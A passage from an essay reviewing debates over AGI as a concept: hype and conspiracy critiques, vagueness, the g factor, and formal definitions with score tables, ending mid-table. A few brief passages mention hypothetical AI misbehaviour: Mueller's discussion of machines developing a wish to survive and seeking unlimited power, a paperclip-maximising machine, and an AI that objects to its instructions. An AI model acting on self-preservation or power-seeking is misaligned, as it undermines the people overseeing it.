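In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls the argument from eugenics guilt by association and a case of the genetic fallacy. That objection is right against any attempt to refute longtermism by pointing to Huxley, though whether the origin of a belief can ever count against it is a harder question. But Gebru and Torres also make a historical claim about the ancestry of these ideas, which is not a fallacy and may be true or false.

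Their boldest historical claim, which Torres made to Hendrix, is that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic of discussion today if these ideologies had never existed. But the ambition is older than most of the bundle. DARPA was already trying to build thinking machines in the early 1980s, before modern transhumanism emerged, and Gubrud's warning about an arms race was not influenced by OpenAI or its rivals. Torres's narrower claim, that people from these movements founded the companies that now lead the field, is better supported. Chinese companies that pursue AGI, such as DeepSeek, could provide another test of the broader claim if their founders had no connection with the seven movements. Hendrix suspects that Silicon Valley has shaped the Chinese vision of the future too, but if that counts as a connection, almost no company could be a counterexample.

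### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Hughes and Sennesh accuse AGI's critics of thinking like conspiracy theorists. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) accuses AGI's believers of the same thing. He, having reported on AI for more than ten years, wrote the article for *MIT Technology Review* after watching AGI move from the fringe of the field to its centre.

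Heaven sees three main resemblances between belief in AGI and conspiracy theories. The belief can survive failed predictions because believers can always move the date. Believers think they have grasped a hidden truth that other people are not ready to see. And they hope that AGI will rescue humanity from its troubles. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, told Heaven that there is "magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI and that it connects well with the religious imagery in conspiracy theories. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) highlights this remark. Heaven also asked why AGI should differ from earlier technologies that people announced as the future. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, answered that computers at least existed. Building on her answer, Heaven writes that a machine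 smarter than people that can do everything is a dream "unmoored from reality", not a technology.

The comparison fits some promises well. Eric Schmidt's plan to leave climate change to AI, for example, is a hope of rescue that no delay could prove wrong.

The comparison to a conspiracy theory fits the rest of the subject less well. A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plot, but companies publicly announce that they are trying to build AGI. The evidence is public too. Anyone can give a model a problem and look at the answer, and mathematicians have now checked models' proofs of theorems that had defeated them for decades. A believer in 2015 who expected machines to do this made a prediction that could have failed but came true. Heaven was writing in October 2025, before most of these results. His description of AGI as a dream with no contact with reality has dated quickly, although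 a defender could say that even these models cannot do everything.

The hope of rescue is common to most religions and many political parties. If it were enough to make a belief resemble a conspiracy theory, so would nearly every movement that has promised a better world. Heaven's point about failed predictions is more useful because it suggests a way to tell a stubborn believer from a reasonable one. After a failed forecast, a reasonable believer explains what they got wrong and changes the next forecast accordingly, instead of only moving the date.

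Believers in AGI can hardly answer a remark about what their beliefs resemble, but the science writer Adam Becker argues with the beliefs directly. According to a review in Lawfare, he takes people such as Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seriously and thinks they are terribly wrong. He thinks they have put their faith in an immortal life in space with limitless energy and ignored the physical limits on what anybody can do, a claim that believers can answer with physics.

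### Deep hype and useful fictions

The sociologists instead want to explain how talk about an uncertain technology affects what people do now, whether or not the people talking are honest.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "deep hype" because nobody can yet check its promises. He argues that it lasts through what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that engineers and investors discuss as if they were already on their way. Readers of a novel know it is fiction, but the same idea seems to have the authority of science when it appears in a technical report or a funding announcement. Such fictions are also much easier to produce than facts.

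A vague promise is also easier to rescue after a disappointment. A company that promises a technology with no fixed use can disappoint people in one area and move its promise to another. Recovery is harder for a company that promises a better form of insulin, because everyone knows it has failed if the drug does not work. Venture capitalists encourage founders to promise too much because they look for companies that might grow enormously. The promises attract money, and the money makes the promises look more credible.

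Belsunces Gonçalves bases this argument on statements and documents by prominent people in the field, including Altman, Hassabis and Andreessen. He sorts them under nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. He calls the paper theoretical and does not explain how he chose the statements, so the quotations illustrate the theory but do not test it. The paper's account of how one event led to another also contains an error in chronology. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's testimony to the Senate on 16 May 2023, but dates the letter to 22 March.

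The section on dates fits the theory less well. Deep hype, by definition, points to an undefined future, but the paper quotes several forecasts with specific years. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis has spoken of 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves says that such shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare any of the dates with a funding round, and disagreement among three men doesn't show that any of them changed his forecast. To test the claim, a researcher could collect each person's forecasts over ten years and see whether the predicted dates move closer when his company needs money.

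Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI is a fiction because it is not technically feasible, and that its promoters always place it just out of reach. This theory was tested in September 2026, when leading figures in the industry declared that AGI had arrived. If they are right, AGI was feasible after all, and even if they are wrong, they have given up the advantage of a goal that nobody can check, since anyone can now compare the claim with the machines. Belsunces Gonçalves could reasonably answer that superintelligence has taken over as the distant promise, as it had for Masayoshi Son at the Stargate announcement. But he would need to say beforehand what superintelligence would have to do to stop being a fiction. Otherwise he could apply the theory to a new promise each time the industry kept an old one.

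### Two essays by the heads of AI companies

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studies a much smaller body of material, two essays published within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten thousand. Barkett reads them closely using critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and omissions support its author's position.

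The view of AGI as a belief system draws on the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of a desirable future that a technology is expected to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to study governments, such as South Korea's when it made nuclear power part of its national development. Barkett extends it to companies, which now help define the future as governments do but don't answer to voters.

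Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays. Each author distances himself from prophecy but then makes prophecies. He presents AGI as the next stage of history, so that it no longer looks like the result of decisions by particular firms. He admits a risk but makes it part of an optimistic story. He also makes his company seem indispensable without mentioning that it is a business.

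The evidence for the first move is good in Amodei's case. He opens by explaining that he has usually avoided talking about the benefits of AI because he does not want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the end of most diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and perhaps an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good. Without accusing him of bad faith, Barkett argues that Amodei's position leads him to sound like a prophet even though he sees the danger of doing so.

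The evidence that Altman disowns prophecy is thin. Barkett quotes a sentence in which Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" and says that the benefits make the risks worth facing. That sentence admits risk, which belongs under the third move, but it doesn't disown prophecy. So the claim that both men disown prophecy and then practise it is supported for only one of them.

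The claim about inevitability fits Altman better than Amodei. Altman writes as if history had been leading up to AI all along, with a Stone Age, an Agricultural Age and an Industrial Age before the Intelligence Age. The passage Barkett quotes from Amodei is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei says that humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". His essay ends with an opportunity to make the future real, and Barkett acknowledges that this implies a choice.

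Barkett argues that the likeness between the essays must come partly from the position the companies share, since rivals with different cultures would otherwise try to sound different. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, and the two men could have learned to write about AI there. Barkett grants that imitation and market pressure may also play a part. There is also no other company to compare them with, because Barkett thinks none is in quite the same position. He thinks this makes his claim more modest and so easier to defend, but it also removes the most obvious way to test it.

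Barkett argues that the essays do more than promote the companies' existing interests, whereas an economist might say that they simply reassure investors and regulators and that no theory of imaginaries is needed to explain them. In Barkett's view, a chief executive who writes to "humanity" helps to create a new role for himself, as a steward whom people should trust to manage the future. If so, rules that force companies to disclose their interests would not be enough. Barkett would prefer public forums in which companies must appear as businesses and argue for what they want alongside everyone else.

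The problem with the method is that almost anything can confirm it. A chief executive's boasts count as prophecy, and his modesty counts as a way of exempting himself from criticism so he can prophesy more effectively. Barkett even treats Amodei's scant mention of Anthropic as a sign of how indispensable he makes the company seem, though frequent mentions would presumably have looked like advertising.

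Barkett sees part of this problem and proposes to distinguish ordinary caution from false caution by whether it narrows the claims that follow or raises real alternatives. The test is sensible, and Amodei does better on it than Barkett allows. He lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and he settles on fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten years, when he might have claimed a thousand. Barkett calls the list "a real analytical effort" but says its function is to make the optimism look like a conclusion, which would also be the function of an honest argument for optimism.

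A fairer test would mix Altman's and Amodei's essays with others by scientists who expect AGI but have no company to promote, and by executives in other industries. Researchers could remove the names and ask readers to mark the four moves. If the scientists made them just as often, the companies' position would not explain them. Barkett also acknowledges having no evidence of how readers respond to the essays. Such evidence would be easy enough to collect. Researchers could give half the readers Amodei's essay as he wrote it and the other half a version without the opening remarks about propaganda and prophets. If those remarks strengthen his authority, as Barkett believes, the first group should trust him more.

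## The case that AGI is too vague to be a scientific goal

The objection that AGI is too vague to be a scientific goal doesn't depend on who profits from it. A malaria vaccine would be worth looking for even if every company involved hoped to get rich from it, because everyone knows what the vaccine has to do. Critics say AGI has no such test of success. If they are right, researchers have a reason to drop the goal.

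### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the fullest version of this case. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues wrote it for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The sixteen authors include Salvaggio, Metcalf and researchers at Google. They describe six traps that lead a field to choose its goals badly, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

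- Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who is chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, discussed Masayoshi Son's White House promise of AGI with Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* She wondered what listeners thought Son was talking about.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal encourages claims that no experiment could refute. One team built a model that linked particular objects with a wider visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination", a word that normally refers to a human faculty.
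- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The authors' example is "universal intelligence", Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposal to measure how well an agent achieves its goals across every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins through luck or incentives and not on its merits. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests, for instance, because high scores bring money and reputation, even when the tests reveal little about how a model will perform in real use.
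- Generality debt: developers put off decisions too, as Salvaggio feared governments would. Mitchell says that they train a model on newspapers, pictures of cats and fan fiction about the band NSYNC, call the mixture "general", and never decide what the model ought to learn.
- Normalised exclusion: the people whom a technology affects, and experts in other fields, have little say in what it is for. In 2015, image recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years later.

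Several of these examples have little to do with AGI. The software that produced the gorilla labels was narrow AI, and researchers can chase scores in any field that has a leaderboard. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science "exists independently of AGI". The authors' distinctive claim is that AGI makes such problems worse, which they support mostly by arguing that the term is vague. They could test this claim by comparing papers that present a result as a step towards AGI with papers with narrower goals, and counting how many in each group stated a hypothesis in advance.

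The authors recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. To support having many goals, they cite the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems. That history is a good argument against giving everybody a single goal, but it also supports letting some researchers pursue AGI, which was itself so unfashionable in 2006 that people hid their interest in it.

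Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also admit that they cannot rule out that AGI only needs a better definition. They would still drop the goal, because "intelligence" and "generality" sound so beneficial that people will project their hopes and fears onto the words however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and any company could claim to be pursuing it. They point out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers, but those checks depend on a specific goal for a specific group, so the overarching goal adds nothing to them.

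### The values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain in an earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence*, why people find it so hard to agree on what AGI is. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Someone who calls a firefighter brave, for example, is both reporting that she went into a burning building and approving of it. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having, and people with different values will decide differently.

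Existing definitions of AGI reflect many decisions about what to count. OpenAI's counts only economically valuable work, which leaves out a father's care for his own children. The scale proposed in "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, whereas Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Most tests examine one machine at a time, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups.

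Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals an agent has. By that standard, a machine that covered the world in paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes recognizing that a goal is not worth pursuing would want to build a machine that could object to its instructions.

The choice of tasks can even determine whether AGI is said to exist. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that they never explained why arithmetic mattered less than translation. Models now prove difficult theorems, so that example is dated, but whoever picks the tasks still strongly influences the answer.

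AGI can be a scientific concept even though defining it involves value judgments. "Health" is a thick concept too, and doctors who disagree about whether ordinary ageing is an illness can still agree on a patient's blood pressure. Similarly, once OpenAI has chosen economically valuable work as its standard, an economist can try to measure how much of that work machines do. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors do not regard the values as a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and give the public a part in choosing them. Their argument is a reason to ask which AGI a company means whenever it uses the term, but not to abandon the concept.

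### What the g factor shows

The idea that people have a general intelligence owes much to a statistical finding. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, so he proposed a single underlying factor, which he called *g*.

To extract *g*, researchers find the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. They calculate a number for this combination, called an eigenvalue, and then repeat the process on the differences that remain. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so if there are ten tests and the first eigenvalue is 5, a single score accounts for half of the variation.

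Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this share is typically 40 to 60 percent in human studies. When different researchers independently put together sets of tests, the resulting versions of *g* correlate with each other above 0.95. *g* also predicts performance at school and work, as well as health. There is little doubt that the statistical pattern is real.

Researchers disagree about what causes *g*. It may only summarise test scores, as a stock market index summarises share prices without pushing any of them up. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of these abilities. Another theory is that abilities help each other to develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from a textbook. Either process could produce *g* without a single underlying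 mental power, and researchers cannot tell from the statistical method alone which explanation is right. *Unsocial Intelligence* adds that teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect some groups' scores more than others', so the tests may measure more than ability.

Researchers have found a similar pattern by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. But newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a general factor regardless of how they work internally. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard and found that a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of the date lowered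 that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent, so much of the pattern remained.

The number of abilities the models have depends partly on how they are counted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single score predicts most benchmark results well, but an analysis of much the same data found a second pattern, "Claudiness". This is a tendency to be strong at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, which was common at the time in Anthropic's Claude models. In Zhu's analysis, standard tests supported keeping only one factor, yet several factors predicted a model's missing scores slightly better than one did. With a different family of prediction methods, one factor predicted them better.

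Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Its share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024. The 64 percent figure comes from four models, too few for a statistical test. A comparison of two groups of seven models shows a smaller fall, from 92 to 77 percent.

Krakauer thinks that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations, but this confuses two meanings of "general". The *g* factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. Suppose ten robots can play only draughts, dominoes and noughts and crosses, and some have faster chips than others. The faster robots would tend to do better at all three games, which would produce a strong general factor, but none of them would be anywhere near AGI.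 A machine that matched people at most cognitive tasks would be AGI in the broad sense even if it used a separate program for each task. Doubts about *g* therefore don't undermine the idea of AGI, and a strong general factor in language models is no evidence that AGI is near.

### Whether the name refers to anything

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," says Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, in the Association for Psychological Science's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, an extract from *Scientific American*. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that these abilities interfere with each other.

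Gopnik's main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* describes exploitation as the kind of intelligence that sets a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. A diner who always orders a dish he likes exploits what he knows and never finds out whether another dish is better. Gopnik thinks human lives are arranged around such trade-offs. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth*, she sees childhood as a protected period for exploring, adulthood as a time for gathering resources, and old age as one for caring and passing on culture.

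Gopnik's argument is a good one against ranking every mind on one scale, because a four-year-old and a forty-year-old are good at different things, but it is weaker against AGI. One person passes through all three stages, and a family can include people at all three at once. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model can set some of them to explore while others carry out plans. Gopnik's trade-offs would make such a system more expensive but not impossible.

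Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, reached the same conclusion from the limits of human ability. In December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system is best at everything, but said a brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

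LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because time and memory are always limited. They added that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that humans can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems, but most definitions of AGI require only the ability to solve those problems. They call these definitions inconsistent because an ability limited to human tasks is not truly general. This is an objection to the word "general", which doesn't usually mean unlimited, since we call doctors general practitioners even though they can't perform heart surgery.

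The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. "It's an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real," she wrote in an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). In her view, science now has richer ideas that explain whatever general intelligence once explained. In a later talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urged scientists to help drive the concept out of research and policy.

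The comparison of AGI to phlogiston is a poor fit for a charge of vagueness. Phlogiston failed because it was definite enough to be tested. If burning released a substance, metals should have become lighter when they burned, but they became heavier. If AGI is too vague to test, it cannot fail in that way. Phlogiston was also supposed to explain something that was already happening, whereas AGI is something people want to build. Engineers in 1900 were right to keep using the term "powered aeroplane", even though it did not yet refer to anything real.

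In a related reply, the blog agrees that general intelligence makes little sense as a scientific goal, because intelligence is made up of distinct abilities, but argues that AGI makes sense as a product. Processing words also involves many abilities, some of them still beyond machines, yet everybody knows what a word processor is. AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for employers to use it instead of hiring people. This defence keeps the concept but makes it less glamorous, since such a product need not resemble a mind.

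Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, focuses more on the stories people tell about AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he finds three fallacies in them. The first is the belief that a machine could have a general, unlimited intelligence. The second is anthropomorphism, the assumption that a machine would develop desires of its own, such as a wish to survive. The third is the assumption that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and human institutions.

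The warning about power is sound, since even a brilliant plan for a factory needs land, steel and permission to build. But a machine could do a great deal of good or harm with far less than unlimited power, and it doesn't need desires to pursue a goal, as any chess program shows. Mueller's last two fallacies also concern what AGI would do once it existed. A dull, obedient AGI could take over most office work with neither desires nor unlimited power, so the two fallacies are objections to predictions of catastrophe, not to the definition of AGI.

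### How vagueness could help developers

Salvaggio told Hendrix that there is "a lot of utility in that vagueness". A company that never specifies what AGI is can call almost any result from any model a step towards it. It can count a model that writes better poems as progress, and also one that writes worse poems but better code. When a model fails at something, the company can say that AGI has not arrived yet. Mitchell adds that the term lets powerful people give a good name to whatever they already wanted to build, by calling it intelligent and general.

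In the same interview, in March 2025, Mitchell predicted that organisations would soon declare that they had reached AGI, because so much money had gone into it. Eighteen months later, leading industry figures did. Her forecast was good, but it is weak evidence that money was the reason, since people who expected the technology to work would have predicted the same announcement. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether the companies had said beforehand what would count as AGI and whether their machines then did it.

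Sceptics can also exploit the vagueness. If nobody has defined AGI, a critic can answer each new ability by saying that real intelligence is something else. Salvaggio (2026) comes close to this in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, his reply to a *Nature* commentary that argued language models already have general intelligence. He says a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. Developers design these models to sound thoughtful, so judging them by how thoughtful they sound is circular.

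That objection is strong where the only evidence is fluent language, as when a lonely person feels that a chatbot understands her. It is much weaker where the result can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio concedes this for code, which either runs or doesn't. The objection is also weaker for a mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step. Salvaggio's preferred remedy is to describe plainly what each machine does, which would limit what sceptics can claim as well as what sellers can.

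### Other vague words in science

Defenders of AGI can reply that science is full of vague terms. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and most proposed definitions have trouble with viruses, which evolve but cannot reproduce without a host cell. "Species" is also hard to define. A common definition relies on which organisms can breed with each other, but it can't be applied to bacteria, which don't mate, or to fossils. Biologists still count species, study how they arise and argue about where one ends and the next begins. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree. They grant that people disagree deeply about privacy and fairness, and that the disagreement over privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology.

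One answer is that "life" and "species" have undisputed examples, while nobody has yet built an undisputed AGI. An oak is alive and a brick is not, even if people disagree about viruses. But AGI also has clear cases at both ends, though one is still hypothetical. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and a machine that could do every intellectual job as well as the best person in it would be. The term is vague for systems in between. This mattered little in 2015, when every existing system was close to the calculator. It matters much more now that models prove famous theorems but have odd weaknesses elsewhere, because it is unclear whether they count as AGI.

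Biologists also tend to say which definition of "species" they are using, and they seldom profit much from the choice. When money depends on it, as when a developer wants to build on the only meadow where a certain butterfly lives, the term's vagueness causes trouble in biology too. People usually solve this by settling on a definition for the purpose at hand. Some researchers have tried to do this for AGI with precise definitions and scores, and Microsoft and OpenAI did it in their contracts.

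### What the critics would put in AGI's place

The simplest replacement for AGI as a goal is a list of specific jobs for AI to do. Mitchell once worked at a company that made technology to assist people, and AGI was not part of its goal. She advises policymakers to ask what a system should be useful for, and then what its makers would have to demonstrate to show that it is. Vallor wants them to ask which capabilities people and the planet need but don't already have, instead of when AGI will arrive.

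Specific goals are easier to check, but they can miss things that nobody thought to list. A funder who had insisted on specific goals in 2018 might well have paid for one program to translate and another to write code, and been surprised when a single language model did both.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. That measure is clearer than most, but they leave "useful" undefined, and being able to surpass people at anything they do is more than many definitions of AGI require.

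In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. They expect AI to have large effects too, but they think adoption limits the speed of change, so no single invention, whatever its name, would transform the economy overnight. For example, a hospital that buys a highly capable model still has to train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes.

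This view could hold even if AI improves a good deal, because it is about how slowly institutions change. Its weak point is the comparison with electricity, because AI models now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and electricity did not design better generators. The word "normal" is also loose if it covers a technology as disruptive as electricity.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in *Science* in 2025 with Gopnik and two other colleagues, calls large models "cultural and social technologies". On this view, a model is more like writing, printing or a library than like a person, because it gives people a new way to use what other people already know. Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* raises the question of whether AI is a real intelligence or "just a very sophisticated library". But models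 now produce proofs that nobody had written before, which a library could not contain. Markets, which Farrell and his colleagues also count as a social technology, are a better comparison, because a market combines scraps of knowledge from thousands of buyers and sellers into a price that none of them knew beforehand.

The comparison with printing raises questions that talk of AGI tends to obscure, such as who should pay the writers whose work was used to train a model and who is responsible when the model spreads a lie. Societies answered similar questions about the press with copyright and libel law, without having to make any judgment about intelligence.

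## The case that AGI is a sound concept whoever profits from it

Defenders of AGI think the concept is sound, whoever gains from it, if someone can define it precisely and people with nothing to sell can test machines against the definition. Jewellers profit from the word "gold", but an independent assayer can still test whether a ring is gold. Rejecting the concept of AGI only because companies like it would be the genetic fallacy. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, which differ in how exact they are and how easily anyone can apply them.

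### A formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most exact definition, though it is also the hardest to use. It proposes a single number for the intelligence of any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. Legg was then at a Swiss research institute and had not yet co-founded DeepMind. He and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and drew one idea from them, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

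They picture the agent as playing a game in rounds. In each round it receives an observation and a reward, then acts, and its action may affect what happens next. The rewards stand for the goal. Researchers use rewards in the same way with animals, which they cannot instruct in words. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
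- μ (mu) is one environment, such as a game of chess. The sum, Σ, covers every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could simulate, provided that the rewards in it never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
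- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the most complex would score 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the most complex and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

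Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligence test may ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simpler explanations to do better on average.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do. There are also infinitely many environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the measure, which a computer can only approximate, and acknowledged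 that this was "not straightforward".

The formula also depends on the choice of computer, because a program's length varies with the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable computers. But even ten bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so two testers with different computers could rank the same agents differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor also gives little weight to tasks that take many bits to describe, such as running a hospital, so a machine that was superb at short puzzles and hopeless at every human job could outscore a doctor.

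Legg and Hutter show that general intelligence can be defined exactly, which some critics do not accept. But their measure sets no threshold for AGI, and no laboratory can use it to determine whether a given model qualifies.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Sixteen years later Legg helped to write a more practical definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A system should be judged by its abilities, so it needs neither consciousness nor a human way of thinking. It should combine breadth with skill. It must handle mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but need not handle physical ones. It must be able to do the work but need not be in use, since a law might prevent people from using a capable system. The tasks should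 be ones that people value in the real world. Finally, the definition should include stages on the way to AGI, like those for self-driving cars.

The stages compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A system at any stage may be narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
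|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

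The scale can explain some disagreements about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI. They think level 2 fits most older definitions best, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to level 4. Two people who disagree may therefore agree about what the machines can do but mean different levels by "AGI".

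Morris and colleagues left the hardest part unfinished. They did not list the tasks, and they declined to say what share of them a system must pass. In one place they require a system to meet the standard on "most" tasks, and in another they expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100 percent, because no person is good at everything. A system that passed 60 percent of the tasks would meet the first description but not the second. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, goes further on the tasks by setting out the parts of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

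Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of the paper still rated AI as "emerging", the level below "competent". Models have improved greatly since, but without an agreed list of tasks and a pass mark, nobody can say for certain whether any has reached "competent".

### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did choose the tasks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". To make this precise, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and is based on a century of psychologists' statistical work on human mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten of these abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and count a score of 100 percent as AGI.

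| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
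| Storing long-term memories | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
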